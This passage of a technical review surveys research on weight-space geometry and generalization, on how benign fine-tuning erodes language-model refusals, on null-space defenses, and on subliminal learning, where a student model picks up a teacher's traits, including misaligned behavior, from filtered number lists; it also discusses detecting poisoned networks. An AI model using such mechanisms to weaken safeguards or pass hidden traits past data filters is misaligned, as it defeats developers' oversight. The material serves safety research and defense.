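In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained small transformers to recognize correctly nested parentheses, an experiment that fits the hard case almost exactly. The training data left out every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but nests them incorrectly, such as "())(". Two rules therefore fit the data perfectly. The Nested rule checks the nesting, while the Equal-Count rule only compares the two totals. Nested correctly rejects the omitted sequences, but Equal-Count accepts them.

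Wang and Murfet measured how adding each kind of training example would change λ for models that had learned each rule. Sequences that were correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses raised λ for Nested models and hardly changed it for Equal-Count models. Both rules reject these sequences, so adding them did not tell the model which rule was right. The researchers then trained 100 new models on each version of the data:

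| Training data | Average accuracy on omitted sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With added "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 |
| With added "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 |

The first intervention worked as predicted, and all 100 models learned Equal-Count. The second also shifted the results in the intended direction, but not for the reason Wang and Murfet expected. They thought "almost equal" sequences would raise λ for Equal-Count models, but λ fell for both kinds of model, and more for Nested ones.

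This is the best evidence here that geometry on the measured data can tell us something about behavior on other data. It goes somewhat further than *Math for AI safety*, which says that researchers observe which of these solutions is chosen afterward rather than predict it. But Wang and Murfet first had to sort their models by testing them on the omitted sequences. A developer with one finished model and no labeled examples of each kind of model could not tell from λ which rule it had learned. The argument also assumes that ordinary training favors the same solutions as a Bayesian learner, which Wang and Murfet describe as a hypothesis with some support.

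### Geometry or the map from weights to functions

Murfet, Hoogland and other proponents of singular learning theory hold that the geometry of the loss around a model's weights reflects the algorithm the model has learned. For example, if two parts of an algorithm can compensate for each other, some combined changes to their weights leave the loss unchanged. Joar Skalse objects in a 2023 forum post, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, that a low learning coefficient need not mean a simple function. Skalse describes a polynomial-fitting learner with 15 parameters and argues that it would select a complicated curve over a simple one that fits equally well. Skalse instead attributes good generalization to the map from weights to functions. On this account, simple functions occupy vastly more of a neural network's weight space than complicated ones, and training roughly samples from the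 weights that fit the data.

In the discussion below the post, Murfet was unsure about the polynomial example but accepted that such learners can exist. He replied that λ measures how hard it is to refine nearly correct weights, which differs from the length of the function's shortest description. He also conceded that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalize well. Skalse agreed that low coefficients probably do go with simplicity in neural networks. Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, added that studying the map could itself count as part of the theory. The remaining disagreement is largely about which line of research will explain more.

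A stronger version of Skalse's point applies to safety. Suppose we add t·g(θ) to a model's output, where t is zero on every measured input and g is any function of the weights. The measured loss stays the same at every point in weight space, so its sharpness, learning coefficient and volumes do too. But g can make the model do anything on inputs where t is not zero. No fact about the measured loss surface can rule this out without a further assumption about how the network is built. The best reply is that real networks aren't built this way, because they reuse many of the same weights for tested and untested inputs. The bracket experiment supports this reply for one small task.

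Another criticism is that the formula with λ log n becomes exact only as n, the amount of data, grows without limit. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that the formula's errors at realistic n could be very large for models with many weights. The post objects to assuming that the theory of singularities explains the experimental results, not to the experiments themselves.

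### Volume as a probability

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the volume itself instead of its scaling. The volume is defined as the probability that randomly initialized weights would land in a region around a trained model where the average KL divergence from that model stays below 0.01 nats. Using the initialization distribution avoids the infinite volumes that Dinh and colleagues found. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability is one in 10^360,000,000.

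Researchers estimate the volume by picking random directions, finding the distance in each at which the divergence crosses the limit, and combining the distances. A few directions in which that distance is unusually long can account for most of the volume, and random sampling nearly always misses them. Favoring directions that look flat helps, but the estimates are still best read as lower bounds.

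A random draw is not a training run, however. If A and B are two regions with low training loss, then

P(A)/P(B) = (volume of A / volume of B) × (density in A / density in B),

where P is the probability that training ends in a region and density is how strongly training concentrates there, relative to random initialization. If A has a thousand times the volume of B but training is a million times denser in B, training ends in B a thousand times as often. Scherlis and Belrose think it likely false that density depends only on the loss. They defend a weaker hypothesis, that volume usually matters more than density when comparing suitable regions. A developer would ideally estimate the share of starting points from which training reaches a given behavior, which is how *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) defines the probability of a function. Scherlis and Belrose leave this for future work.

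Scherlis and Belrose tested volume on a version of the hard case. They trained an image classifier normally and a "poisoned" copy with an added incentive to do badly on a separate set of images. The two behaved indistinguishably on the clean training images, but the poisoned network had a smaller volume, as they had predicted, even when they computed volume from those images alone. They hope such measurements could eventually help detect backdoors.

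The result is encouraging, but the poisoned network had the larger volume until about 30,000 steps into training, so a single measurement means little without a clean copy at the same stage for comparison. Volume also cannot distinguish the two toy models. Because v has no effect on the test prompts, the regions around v = 0 and v = −0.6 are the same set of weights, which contains both the model that refuses the untested prompts and the one that mostly complies.

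## How curvature can carry benign training toward lost safety

The shape of the loss around a finished model affects where further training takes the weights, though it may reveal little about the model's dispositions. Training on harmless data can weaken refusals, and one proposed explanation is that the weights start moving in a direction that doesn't affect safety, then curve into one that damages it.

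### Why an unrelated update should miss safety

Suppose only a few directions in weight space affect whether a model refuses. An unrelated update should then be nearly perpendicular to them, like almost any direction in so large a space, and leave safety alone. Springer and colleagues turn this reassuring argument into a theorem in order to argue against it. If an update has length η and a random direction, the expected damage to safety, measured by the KL divergence on safety prompts, is

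η² Tr(F) / (2n),

apart from terms of order η³. Here n is the number of weights, F is the Fisher information matrix for the safety prompts, and Tr(F) is the sum of its eigenvalues.

For example, suppose a model has 7 billion weights, and ten eigenvalues of F are 100 while the rest are zero. An update of length 0.1 along one of the ten sensitive directions does ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 nats of damage. A random update of the same length does about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats on average.

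Real fine-tuning does far more damage than this. Springer and colleagues cite experiments in which fewer than 100 training steps on ordinary instructions sharply reduced refusals, and the drop came within five steps. They also cite an experiment in which removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while removing a random 3% had almost no effect.

These results don't show why training updates move the weights along sensitive directions. The simplest explanation is that the fine-tuning gradient points partly along one of them from the start, in which case damage begins immediately and grows with the square of training time. Springer and colleagues focus on a less obvious case, where the gradient starts out almost perpendicular to every sensitive direction but training still damages safety.

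### The Alignment Instability Condition

Their analysis uses gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. Time t in this limit corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. If g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the original weights and H is its Hessian, then

θ(t) − θ(0) = −t g + ½t² Hg + terms of order t³.

The first term moves the weights in a straight line against the gradient. The second bends that path, because the gradient changes as the weights move. Even if g is perpendicular to the sensitive directions, Hg may not be.

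Let P be the projection onto the d leading eigenvectors of F, which Springer and colleagues call the alignment sensitivity subspace. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

- Low-rank sensitivity: the d-th eigenvalue of F is at least λ, and all the smaller ones add up to at most ε.
- Initial orthogonality: the part of the gradient inside the subspace, Pg, has length at most ε.
- Curvature coupling: the bend has a substantial part inside the subspace. Weighted by sensitivity, its length ‖F^(1/2)PHg‖ is at least γ.

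A model with two weights, x and y, can satisfy all three. Suppose its output on safety prompts is a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean y and variance 1, and the fine-tuning loss is −x − 2xy. At the starting point (0, 0), the gradient is (−1, 0), so training at first changes only x, which has no effect on safety. But once x is positive, increasing y also lowers the loss. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about t². Here ε = 0 and γ = 2.

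### From drift to a fourth-power law

Under the condition, Springer and colleagues prove that the weights drift into the sensitive subspace by at least

γt²/2 − εt,

minus a term of order t³, with the drift weighted by sensitivity as before. To second order, the damage is at least half the square of the drift. When ε = 0, the leading term is therefore γ²t⁴/8, and doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. Damage from an overlap present at the start would only quadruple. In the two-weight model the formula gives t⁴/2, which matches y²/2.

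When ε is above zero, the drift bound is negative, and so uninformative, until t = 2ε/γ. With γ = 2 and ε = 0.1, that is t = 0.1. The proof in the appendix also multiplies ε by the square root of the largest eigenvalue of F, so if that eigenvalue is 100, the bound stays negative ten times as long. The theorem holds only up to some unspecified time, while the t³ terms are still small, and that time may come before the bound becomes positive.

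The last step, from drift to damage, has a more serious problem. The second-order formula for damage omits terms of third order in the distance the weights move. Over a time t, that distance is roughly proportional to t, so the omitted terms could be as large as a multiple of t³. The proof subtracts a t³ term and then drops it, even though such a term is larger than any multiple of t⁴ when t is small enough.

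A change to the two-weight model shows that this gap matters. Suppose the mean output is y − x² instead of y. The Fisher matrix at the starting point, ε and γ all stay the same, so the condition still holds. But x² now cancels y almost exactly, and the damage grows as t⁸/2. At t = 0.1 it is about 5 × 10⁻⁹ nats, ten thousand times less than the quartic law predicts. This cancellation is contrived, but the reverse case, fourth-power damage without curvature coupling, is less so. If the fine-tuning loss is just −x, the path is straight and γ is zero, yet the damage is t⁴/2 because the output depends on x². Curvature coupling therefore doesn't guarantee fourth-power growth, and observing such growth would not prove that the path had bent, though neither example affects the drift theorem.

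The theory also idealizes the model and its training. It assumes the original model is ideal, so no update can improve safety. An appendix weakens this assumption but still rules out improvements larger than third order, whereas a real model usually has room to get safer. The theory models training as gradient flow, which leaves out the noise of small batches and the rescaling that optimizers such as Adam apply to gradients. Another appendix allows the sensitive subspace to rotate during training, but the result then holds only if curvature coupling outweighs the rotation. Springer and colleagues call the damage "structurally inevitable", but this applies only to models and tasks that meet the condition.

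### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues first checked for low-rank sensitivity. For each weight matrix, they computed gradients on 100 safe answers, compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers by random projection, and built a Fisher matrix from the results. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. A matrix made from 100 gradients has at most 100 eigenvalues above zero, so some of this pattern is guaranteed, but the steep decline among the largest eigenvalues supports the first part of the condition.

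They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets. Another language model rated the harmfulness of the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5, and the table gives the average ratings.

| Training data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, all weights | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
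| 100 random instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 math problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 instructions selected by their gradients | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Explicitly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Fine-tuning on math problems badly damaged Qwen's safety but hardly affected LLaMA's. Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the LoRA runs on LLaMA ended very slightly less harmful than the original model.

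To predict the damage, they define an overlap score for each weight matrix,

(Rv)ᵀF(Rv),

where v is the change to the matrix written as one long list and R is the random projection. This is the second-order damage formula without the factor of ½, applied to compressed weights. When they trained all the weights, the score was clearly higher for the two bad-advice datasets, which can also cause broader misbehavior known as emergent misalignment, than for the benign ones. It did not clearly pick out the 100 selected instructions. Under LoRA, it had no clear relationship with harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, which the original Fisher matrix doesn't cover, or that damage under LoRA depends more on curvature. They did not test either explanation.

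A developer can compute the overlap score only after training the model, because it requires the finished update. The score is also the same whether the weights entered the sensitive subspace directly or by curving into it. Its partial success is therefore evidence that sensitive directions matter, but little evidence about curvature. The experiments did not measure the initial overlap, γ, or the fourth-power exponent. Measuring the exponent would require tracking the KL divergence at several early points in training and checking whether it grows about 16-fold each time t doubles, but Springer and colleagues report only the harmfulness of finished models.

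### Whether safety has directions of its own

Researchers disagree about whether safety occupies a separate part of weight space. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that gradients from refusal examples lie in a low-rank subspace, and that a single example produces nearly the same gradient direction as a whole batch. These results are consistent with safety depending on a few directions, but those directions could also matter for everything else the model does.

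Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this on five Llama and Qwen models. They found the largest directions of the weight change from each base model to its aligned version. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on either math or harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions. This part had more effect than an equally large part in random directions, but it increased math ability and harmfulness alike.

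Next they trained on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful data. For Qwen2.5-3B, the full update raised math accuracy from 61% to 73% and harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a five-point scale. With half the directions projected away, accuracy was 65% and harmfulness was 1.69, so about a third of the added accuracy and two-fifths of the added harm remained. When they compared the aligned models' updates, the harmful update overlapped more with the math update than with the alignment update.

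Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is entangled with general learning and that subspace-based defenses face fundamental limits. This does not refute the Alignment Instability Condition. They derive their directions from weight changes rather than the Fisher matrix, and the condition requires only that safety be sensitive to a few directions, even if other abilities also depend on them. But if safety and general learning do share directions, the fine-tuning gradient is unlikely to start out orthogonal to the ones safety depends on. The gradient from math training, for example, would probably have a component along them from the first step, so benign training could damage safety even without curvature.

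Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a different account in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They argue that a fine-tuned model still recognizes harmful requests, but that its last layers no longer route this recognition into a refusal. Fine-tuning a safety-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmless instructions raised the attack success rate from 0% to 85.7%. Retraining on ten safety examples brought it back to 0%, and starting each answer with an apology cut it to 34.9% without retraining. This easy recovery suggests that the fine-tuned model still had most of what it needed to refuse.

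They also tested separately whether conflict between gradients explains the damage. Training on 100 random instructions gave an attack success rate of 83.0%, while training on the 100 whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training still gave 54.2%. Some of the damage thus seems to depend on the initial gradient, but much of it remains when that gradient looks harmless. The bend that Springer and colleagues describe could explain the rest, as could overlap with sensitive directions that a comparison with harmful training doesn't detect.

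Guo and colleagues trace the failure to the last layer, but one part of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They copied the safe model's internal state after the last layer into the damaged model, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But that state almost completely determines the next word, so copying it would have restored the preference wherever the damage was.

Their Fisher measurements are more informative. Safety training lowered the largest eigenvalue for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it 11.2-fold in one matrix of the last layer. The corresponding rise for science questions, in a model trained on them, was 1.2-fold. A Fisher matrix computed before fine-tuning could therefore badly underestimate how sensitive safety becomes during it. The rise could also be a result of the damage to safety, because these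 matrices use the gradient of the refusal probability, and that gradient grows whenever refusals become less certain. In the one-weight toy model from the first section, a fall in the refusal rate from 99% to 95% raises the squared gradient 25-fold. This effect wouldn't explain why the middle layers kept getting flatter while the last ones sharpened.

### Null-space and reparameterization defenses

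A null-space defense modifies each update so that it doesn't change a layer's output on chosen inputs, whether or not the training data is related to safety. Suppose the layer multiplies its input by a matrix W. The developer runs a set of harmful prompts through the original model and records the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix X. If ΔW·X = 0, changing W by ΔW leaves the layer's output on those inputs the same.

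The developer first computes the eigenvectors of XXᵀ with eigenvalue zero, which are the directions orthogonal to every recorded input. If Π is the projection onto their span, replacing ΔW with ΔW·Π guarantees that the update doesn't change the layer's output for any recorded input. For example, if every recorded input is a multiple of (1, 0), the projection sets the first column of ΔW to zero and keeps the second. The layer's output for (1, 0) then stays the same, but its output for a new harmful input (1, 0.5) changes by half of the second column.

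Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, combine such a projection with LoRA in a method called GuardSpace. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on math problems mixed with 10% unsafe examples. After ordinary LoRA training, 56.0% of its answers to new malicious prompts were unsafe, compared with 3.6% after GuardSpace. Math accuracy was 23.8% with LoRA and 28.0% with GuardSpace. When the training data was clean math, GuardSpace lowered the unsafe share from 8.8% to 2.8%. GuardSpace also starts LoRA from parts of the weights that matter little for safety, but that starting point alone, without the projection, left 52.0% of answers unsafe.

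With 120 recorded prompts, 24.8% of answers were unsafe, while with more than 220 the share settled at about 4% to 6%. These results count against the pessimistic conclusion of Ponkshe and colleagues, since accuracy did not fall along with harmfulness. However, the two projections differ, because GuardSpace protects the layer's response to particular inputs and doesn't need to find directions that are special to safety.

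Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, instead change the coordinates in which training happens. They compute the main directions of each layer's inputs on harmful prompts with safe refusals, and rewrite the weight matrix in terms of those directions. They then freeze the 10% of the new coefficients that most affect the loss on refusals, and train the rest. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the results after fine-tuning on math were:

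| Method | Average attack success | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Train all weights | 20.78% | 41.17% |
| Freeze important weights in the original coordinates | 9.17% | 40.41% |
| Freeze important coefficients in the new coordinates | 6.90% | 38.99% |

Most of the improvement in this comparison came from freezing, with a smaller gain from the new coordinates. The new coordinates seemed to matter much more in another experiment on a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B. Freezing 10% of the original weights reduced attack success from 53.84% to 33.95%, while freezing 10% of the new coefficients reduced it to 14.67%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, freezing only 1% of the new coefficients worked about as well as freezing 10%. Since optimizers such as Adam behave differently in different coordinates, some of the benefit may come from the change of coordinates itself. Kim and colleagues' method also offers no guarantee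 like ΔW·X = 0, because the unfrozen coefficients still act on harmful inputs.

### When a fixed projection expires

Springer and colleagues warn that null-space defenses protect a model only temporarily, because the sensitive subspace turns as the weights move. This is true of projections built from gradients or Fisher matrices. In the two-weight model with mean output y − x², only y affects the output to first order at the start, so a projection fixed at that point forbids changes to y and allows any change to x. By the time training has moved x to 1, the mean has fallen by 1 and the damage is 0.5 nats. If the developer recomputed the projection after every tiny step, the weights would follow the curve y = x² and the output would stay the same.

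*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses this remedy for the reverse problem of protecting general abilities during safety training. It recomputes the protected directions every K steps, so the protection holds only to first order and can become outdated between recomputations. With repeated updates, each new set of protected directions also leaves less room for learning. *SafeAnchor* (2026), which combines a Fisher-based projection with safety monitoring, kept over 93% of a model's original safety through three successive adaptations. Longer sequences could use up the free directions, though this had not happened after five adaptations.

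The projection in GuardSpace works differently, because ΔW·Π·X = 0 holds exactly for an update of any size. If every trained layer has such a projection, the protection extends through the whole network. The first layer's outputs on the recorded prompts stay the same, so the next layer receives its recorded inputs, and the same holds for each later layer. Curvature can't move the weights out of the permitted set, because the projection applies at every step. The drift theorem of Springer and colleagues covers training without a projection, so it doesn't show that this protection expires. In an eight-epoch run by Zhang and colleagues, attack success stayed close to its minimum throughout, but without the projection it rose above 20% after six or seven epochs.

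But exact protection may not be available. A layer with 4,096 input dimensions has no unused directions if the recorded inputs span them all, and 520 prompts of 20 tokens each would supply more than 10,000 input vectors. A developer can then allow updates in directions that the recorded inputs use only slightly, as *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does. Each layer's output on those prompts may now change a little, and the change can grow with the size of the update. The next layer then receives inputs that no longer match the recorded ones, so its projection is slightly out of date. To limit this, the method penalizes changes to internal features associated with refusal, and remeasures those features on harmful prompts in every batch.

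Even an exact projection protects only the tokens that the developer recorded. If the developer recorded only prompts, the projection preserves the probabilities for the first token of the answer but not for later ones, so the model could begin with the same apology and then comply. The projection also lets training change the model in directions that the recorded prompts don't use, and a harmful request in another language may use some of those directions.

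## What one-step theorems about training prove

The drift theorem in the last section covers a short stretch at the start of training, but other theorems cover only a single step. The best-known one concerns subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's traits by training on outputs that seem unrelated to them. If this can happen with a dangerous trait, a developer could remove every visible sign of the trait from the training data and still pass it on to the student.

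### Number lists and handwritten digits

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported the effect in *Subliminal Learning*. In their main experiment, the teacher and student are copies of the same language model. The teacher receives a system prompt that gives it a preference for owls, and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter discards any answer that contains anything other than numbers. After training on the remaining answers, without the system prompt, the student names the owl as its favorite animal more often than before. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* that the same procedure can transfer misaligned behavior.

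*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original experiments found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct found it only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. The effect can be large when it occurs. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) repeated the cat experiment on Qwen with 10,000 number lists, and the share of answers naming cats rose from 2.0% to 67.7%.

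Cloud and colleagues found that transfer failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. Blank and colleagues saw the same failure within one model family. When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model taught Qwen models of four other sizes, the students' preference for cats changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points.

A second demonstration by Cloud and colleagues used images instead of language. Their small classifier had ten outputs for the ten digits and three auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, with no training on the auxiliary outputs. The student started from the same initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's three auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. It then classified more than half of real digits correctly, although it had never trained on a digit or a label. *Why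 Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment in which the student's accuracy was 75.2% when it shared the teacher's starting weights and 9.5%, about the level of guessing, when it did not.

### The theorem and why it holds

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain these results. It has three conditions:

- The teacher and student start from the same weights, θ₀.
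- The teacher has moved a small distance from θ₀, by a displacement d that came from one gradient step on its own loss.
- The student takes one small gradient step toward matching the teacher's outputs, on any set of inputs.

The student's step then never points away from d. It also lowers the teacher's own loss, unless d has no first-order effect on the outputs the student imitates.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out the core of the argument. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix that lists how fast each imitated output changes with each weight at θ₀. Because d is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student minimizes half the squared difference, its gradient is −JᵀJd, so a step with learning rate η moves it by

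ηJᵀJd.

The inner product of this step with the teacher's displacement is

dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²,

which is never negative. And since d points against the gradient of the teacher's loss, any step with a positive inner product lowers that loss too, provided the step is small enough. In the digit experiment, that loss measures how badly the model classifies digits.

If the student minimizes KL divergence instead, the Fisher information matrix F for the imitation inputs replaces JᵀJ. The inner product becomes η·dᵀFd, which is about 2η times the KL divergence between the teacher and the original model on those inputs. So the inner product is larger when the teacher's training changed its answers on those inputs more.

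The derivation requires the student and teacher to share a starting point, but it doesn't depend on what the inputs mean, so number lists or random noise can work as well as text about owls. If the student starts from other weights, its outputs differ from the teacher's mainly because the two models started out different, and Jd no longer describes the gap.

However, the theorem does not directly cover the best-known experiments, in which a system prompt gives the teacher its trait. The teacher then has the same weights as the student, so d is zero. The theorem applies more naturally to teachers that acquired the trait by fine-tuning, which Cloud and colleagues also tested. In Blank and colleagues' version, a fine-tuned teacher had a weaker effect than a prompted one, and its student reached a cat preference of 19.2% after nine passes through the data.

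### What does not follow

Suppose a model has two weights and the imitated output depends only on the first, so J = (1, 0). The teacher moves by d = (0.1, 1), and the student takes one step with η = 1, which moves it by (0.1, 0). The inner product of the two moves is 0.01, which is positive as the theorem guarantees, but the cosine between them is only about 0.1. The student now matches the teacher's output exactly, so further training on that output would not change its weights. Its second weight has not moved at all, although the change in that weight makes up nearly all of the teacher's move.

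A particular trait may not transfer either. If a trait depends only on the second weight, this student does not acquire it. If the trait's strength is instead the second weight minus twice the first, the teacher's move raises it by 0.8 and the student's lowers it by 0.2. The theorem still holds because it concerns the loss the teacher trained on, and a trait named afterward can depend on the weights differently.

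The guarantee also covers only the first step. If J stayed constant, as in lazy training, gradient descent with a small enough learning rate would not move the student away from the teacher at any later step. In most training, J changes as the weights move, and the theorem does not limit that change.

Finally, the theorem assumes plain gradient descent, but most experiments with language models use Adam, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. Suppose J = (1, −0.5) and d = (1, 1.5). Plain gradient descent moves the student by η(0.25, −0.125), and the inner product of this step with d is 0.0625η. Adam moves the student by about η(1, −1), and the inner product is about −0.5η, so Adam's first step can take the student away from the teacher.

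### From one step to a full training run

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, measured what happens after the first step. They repeated the digit experiment from 100 random starting points and, at each step, compared the student's imitation gradient with the gradient that would improve its digit classification. The two had a positive inner product on 78% of steps, but their average cosine was only 0.0075. Two random directions in a network of this size, about 270,000 weights, typically have a cosine of about 0.002, positive or negative.

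This weak overlap was enough to teach the student. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each imitation gradient that also improved digit classification, average accuracy fell from 55.3% to 10.1%, although the student learned to match the auxiliary outputs just as well. This is good evidence that the theorem's mechanism operates throughout training, at least in this small network. But without the intervention, final accuracy ranged from 26% to 76% depending on the starting point, and the theorem can't be used to predict where in that range a student will finish.

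Li and colleagues try to extend the theory to many steps. In the one-step case, they show that imitation changes the student's digit scores by the push toward the correct answer multiplied by a matrix of the form MMᵀ. Such a matrix can weaken the push but never reverse it. The theory correctly predicts that more auxiliary outputs help, up to a point, and that freezing the layers shared by all the outputs prevents transfer. Over many steps, two more terms appear, one from changes in the Jacobian and one from the teacher's training on other examples. Li and colleagues assume that both are noise that averages out. This assumption fits the measurements of Kitkana and Arora, but the multi-step result depends on it and so is not a guarantee.

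Liu and colleagues give a similar account for language models. They score each number list by its preference gap, which is how much more probable the list is under the biased system prompt than under neutral prompts. They then track how far the student drifts toward the trait. Their accumulation theorem splits this drift into a signal S from the preference gaps and a remainder N, and states that the drift is positive whenever S exceeds the size of N. This follows from simple arithmetic, but whether S is that large has to be tested experimentally.

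In their experiments, a single example's preference gap correlated only weakly with the drift from one step on it (0.05 to 0.27). Over 200 steps, the correlation was 0.77 to 0.85. This suggests that small effects add up, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because the 200-step figures come from ten students, each trained on a group of examples with similar gaps. Averaging over a group removes much of the noise that weakens correlations between single examples. Stronger evidence is that penalizing drift in the trait's direction cut malicious answers from 29.6% to 6.5%. To use this defense, a developer has to know which trait to look for.

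*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that traits often spike and then recede during training rather than accumulating steadily. It also finds that transfer falls substantially when a KL penalty keeps the student near the original model early in training and then fades. Kitkana and Arora tried the same remedy on the digit classifier, but it lowered accuracy only from 55.3% to 49.0%. The student learned more slowly at first and caught up as the penalty faded.

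### Full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent

The theorem applies to a student that trains all its weights with plain gradient descent, which turned out to be one of the hardest settings for producing the effect in language models. Blank and colleagues found no trait transfer under full fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-3-7B. LoRA students trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) did not acquire the trait either, even when their training loss was as low as with Adam. Blank and colleagues traced this to a small fraction of LoRA weights with very large gradients, which dominated the updates and drowned out a weak but consistent signal.

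Nief and colleagues also saw no transfer under full fine-tuning. Transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks, and they concluded that it is an artifact of LoRA. Transfer also depended heavily on context. One student, trained with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, named wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt but in only 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt, so testing it under only one prompt could easily have missed the trait.

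Later experiments show that neither LoRA nor Adam is necessary for transfer. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, and the peak at intermediate ranks disappeared. With about 25,800 number lists, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, and a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. More data strengthened transfer and made it possible with SGD, but full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more data than rank-2 LoRA. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced transfer in the small model Pythia-160M using full fine-tuning with plain SGD, though SGD needed a much higher learning rate than Adam.

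These results are compatible with the theorem, because a positive first step can have an effect too small to measure. Feng and colleagues also found that penalizing large weight changes made transfer stronger. At 10,000 examples, a rank-256 student barely acquired the trait without a penalty, but with one it matched or exceeded an unpenalized rank-8 student. They reported each setting at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so the penalized students did not necessarily stay closer to the original weights. Even so, a developer cannot assume that a penalty on weight changes keeps hidden traits out.

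### Steering vectors or noise

Blank and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal signals to shift its behavior toward some trait. They found that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector and that the student learns a similar one. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the number lists, the trait almost never transferred. Undoing the corresponding shift in the trained student removed more than half of the trait. The mechanism also helps explain why only some traits transfer. Across 16 animals, the traits that a steering vector could induce directly were mostly the ones that students picked up (a rank correlation of 0.75).

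In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) reach a different conclusion about prompted teachers. In their experiments with Gemma 2B and Llama-3.1-8B, a student learned a steering vector if its teacher had used one. If the teacher had a system prompt instead, the student acquired the trait without learning a matching vector. A steering vector trained directly on the same number lists did not reproduce the effect.

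Differences in measurement may explain part of the conflict. Hadley and Gultepe took their reference vector from requests such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues measured the shift that the system prompt caused on number prompts. That difference would not explain why the directly trained vector failed, but the two groups also used mostly different models. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not cover the digit classifier. When they let the student change only its bias terms, which act like steering vectors, its accuracy stayed near 10%.

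Hadley and Gultepe argue that accidental structure in the weights connects a love of owls to particular numbers. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights, then made both the teacher and the student from that noisy copy. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. If learned associations, such as cats having nine lives, carried the signal, noise should have weakened it. The result supports their view but, as they acknowledge, does not prove that accidental structure drives transfer in ordinary models.

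In the kernel, steering and noise accounts, the number lists need not mean anything, and the student can decode them because it shares internal structure with the teacher. Li and colleagues go further and call shared starting weights a strict prerequisite, but the theorem shows only that they are sufficient for a first step toward the teacher. Tang and colleagues found exceptions when they trained many Pythia students on number lists from teachers with different starting weights and a different order of training data. Of these students, 19% favored the target animal more than any control student did, a far larger share than chance would produce. The median gain among that 19% was only 0.8 percentage points, compared with 35.3 points when teacher and student came from the same model.

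Some of this transfer may depend on simple statistics that affect different models in similar ways. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn independently at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the same-model effect remained in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. In another experiment, the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, and traits transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The probabilities for animal names probably account for much of this transfer. In a related test with Pythia models of two sizes, almost nothing transferred from the smaller to the larger when Tang and colleagues left those names out of the loss.

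### When the teacher moves far

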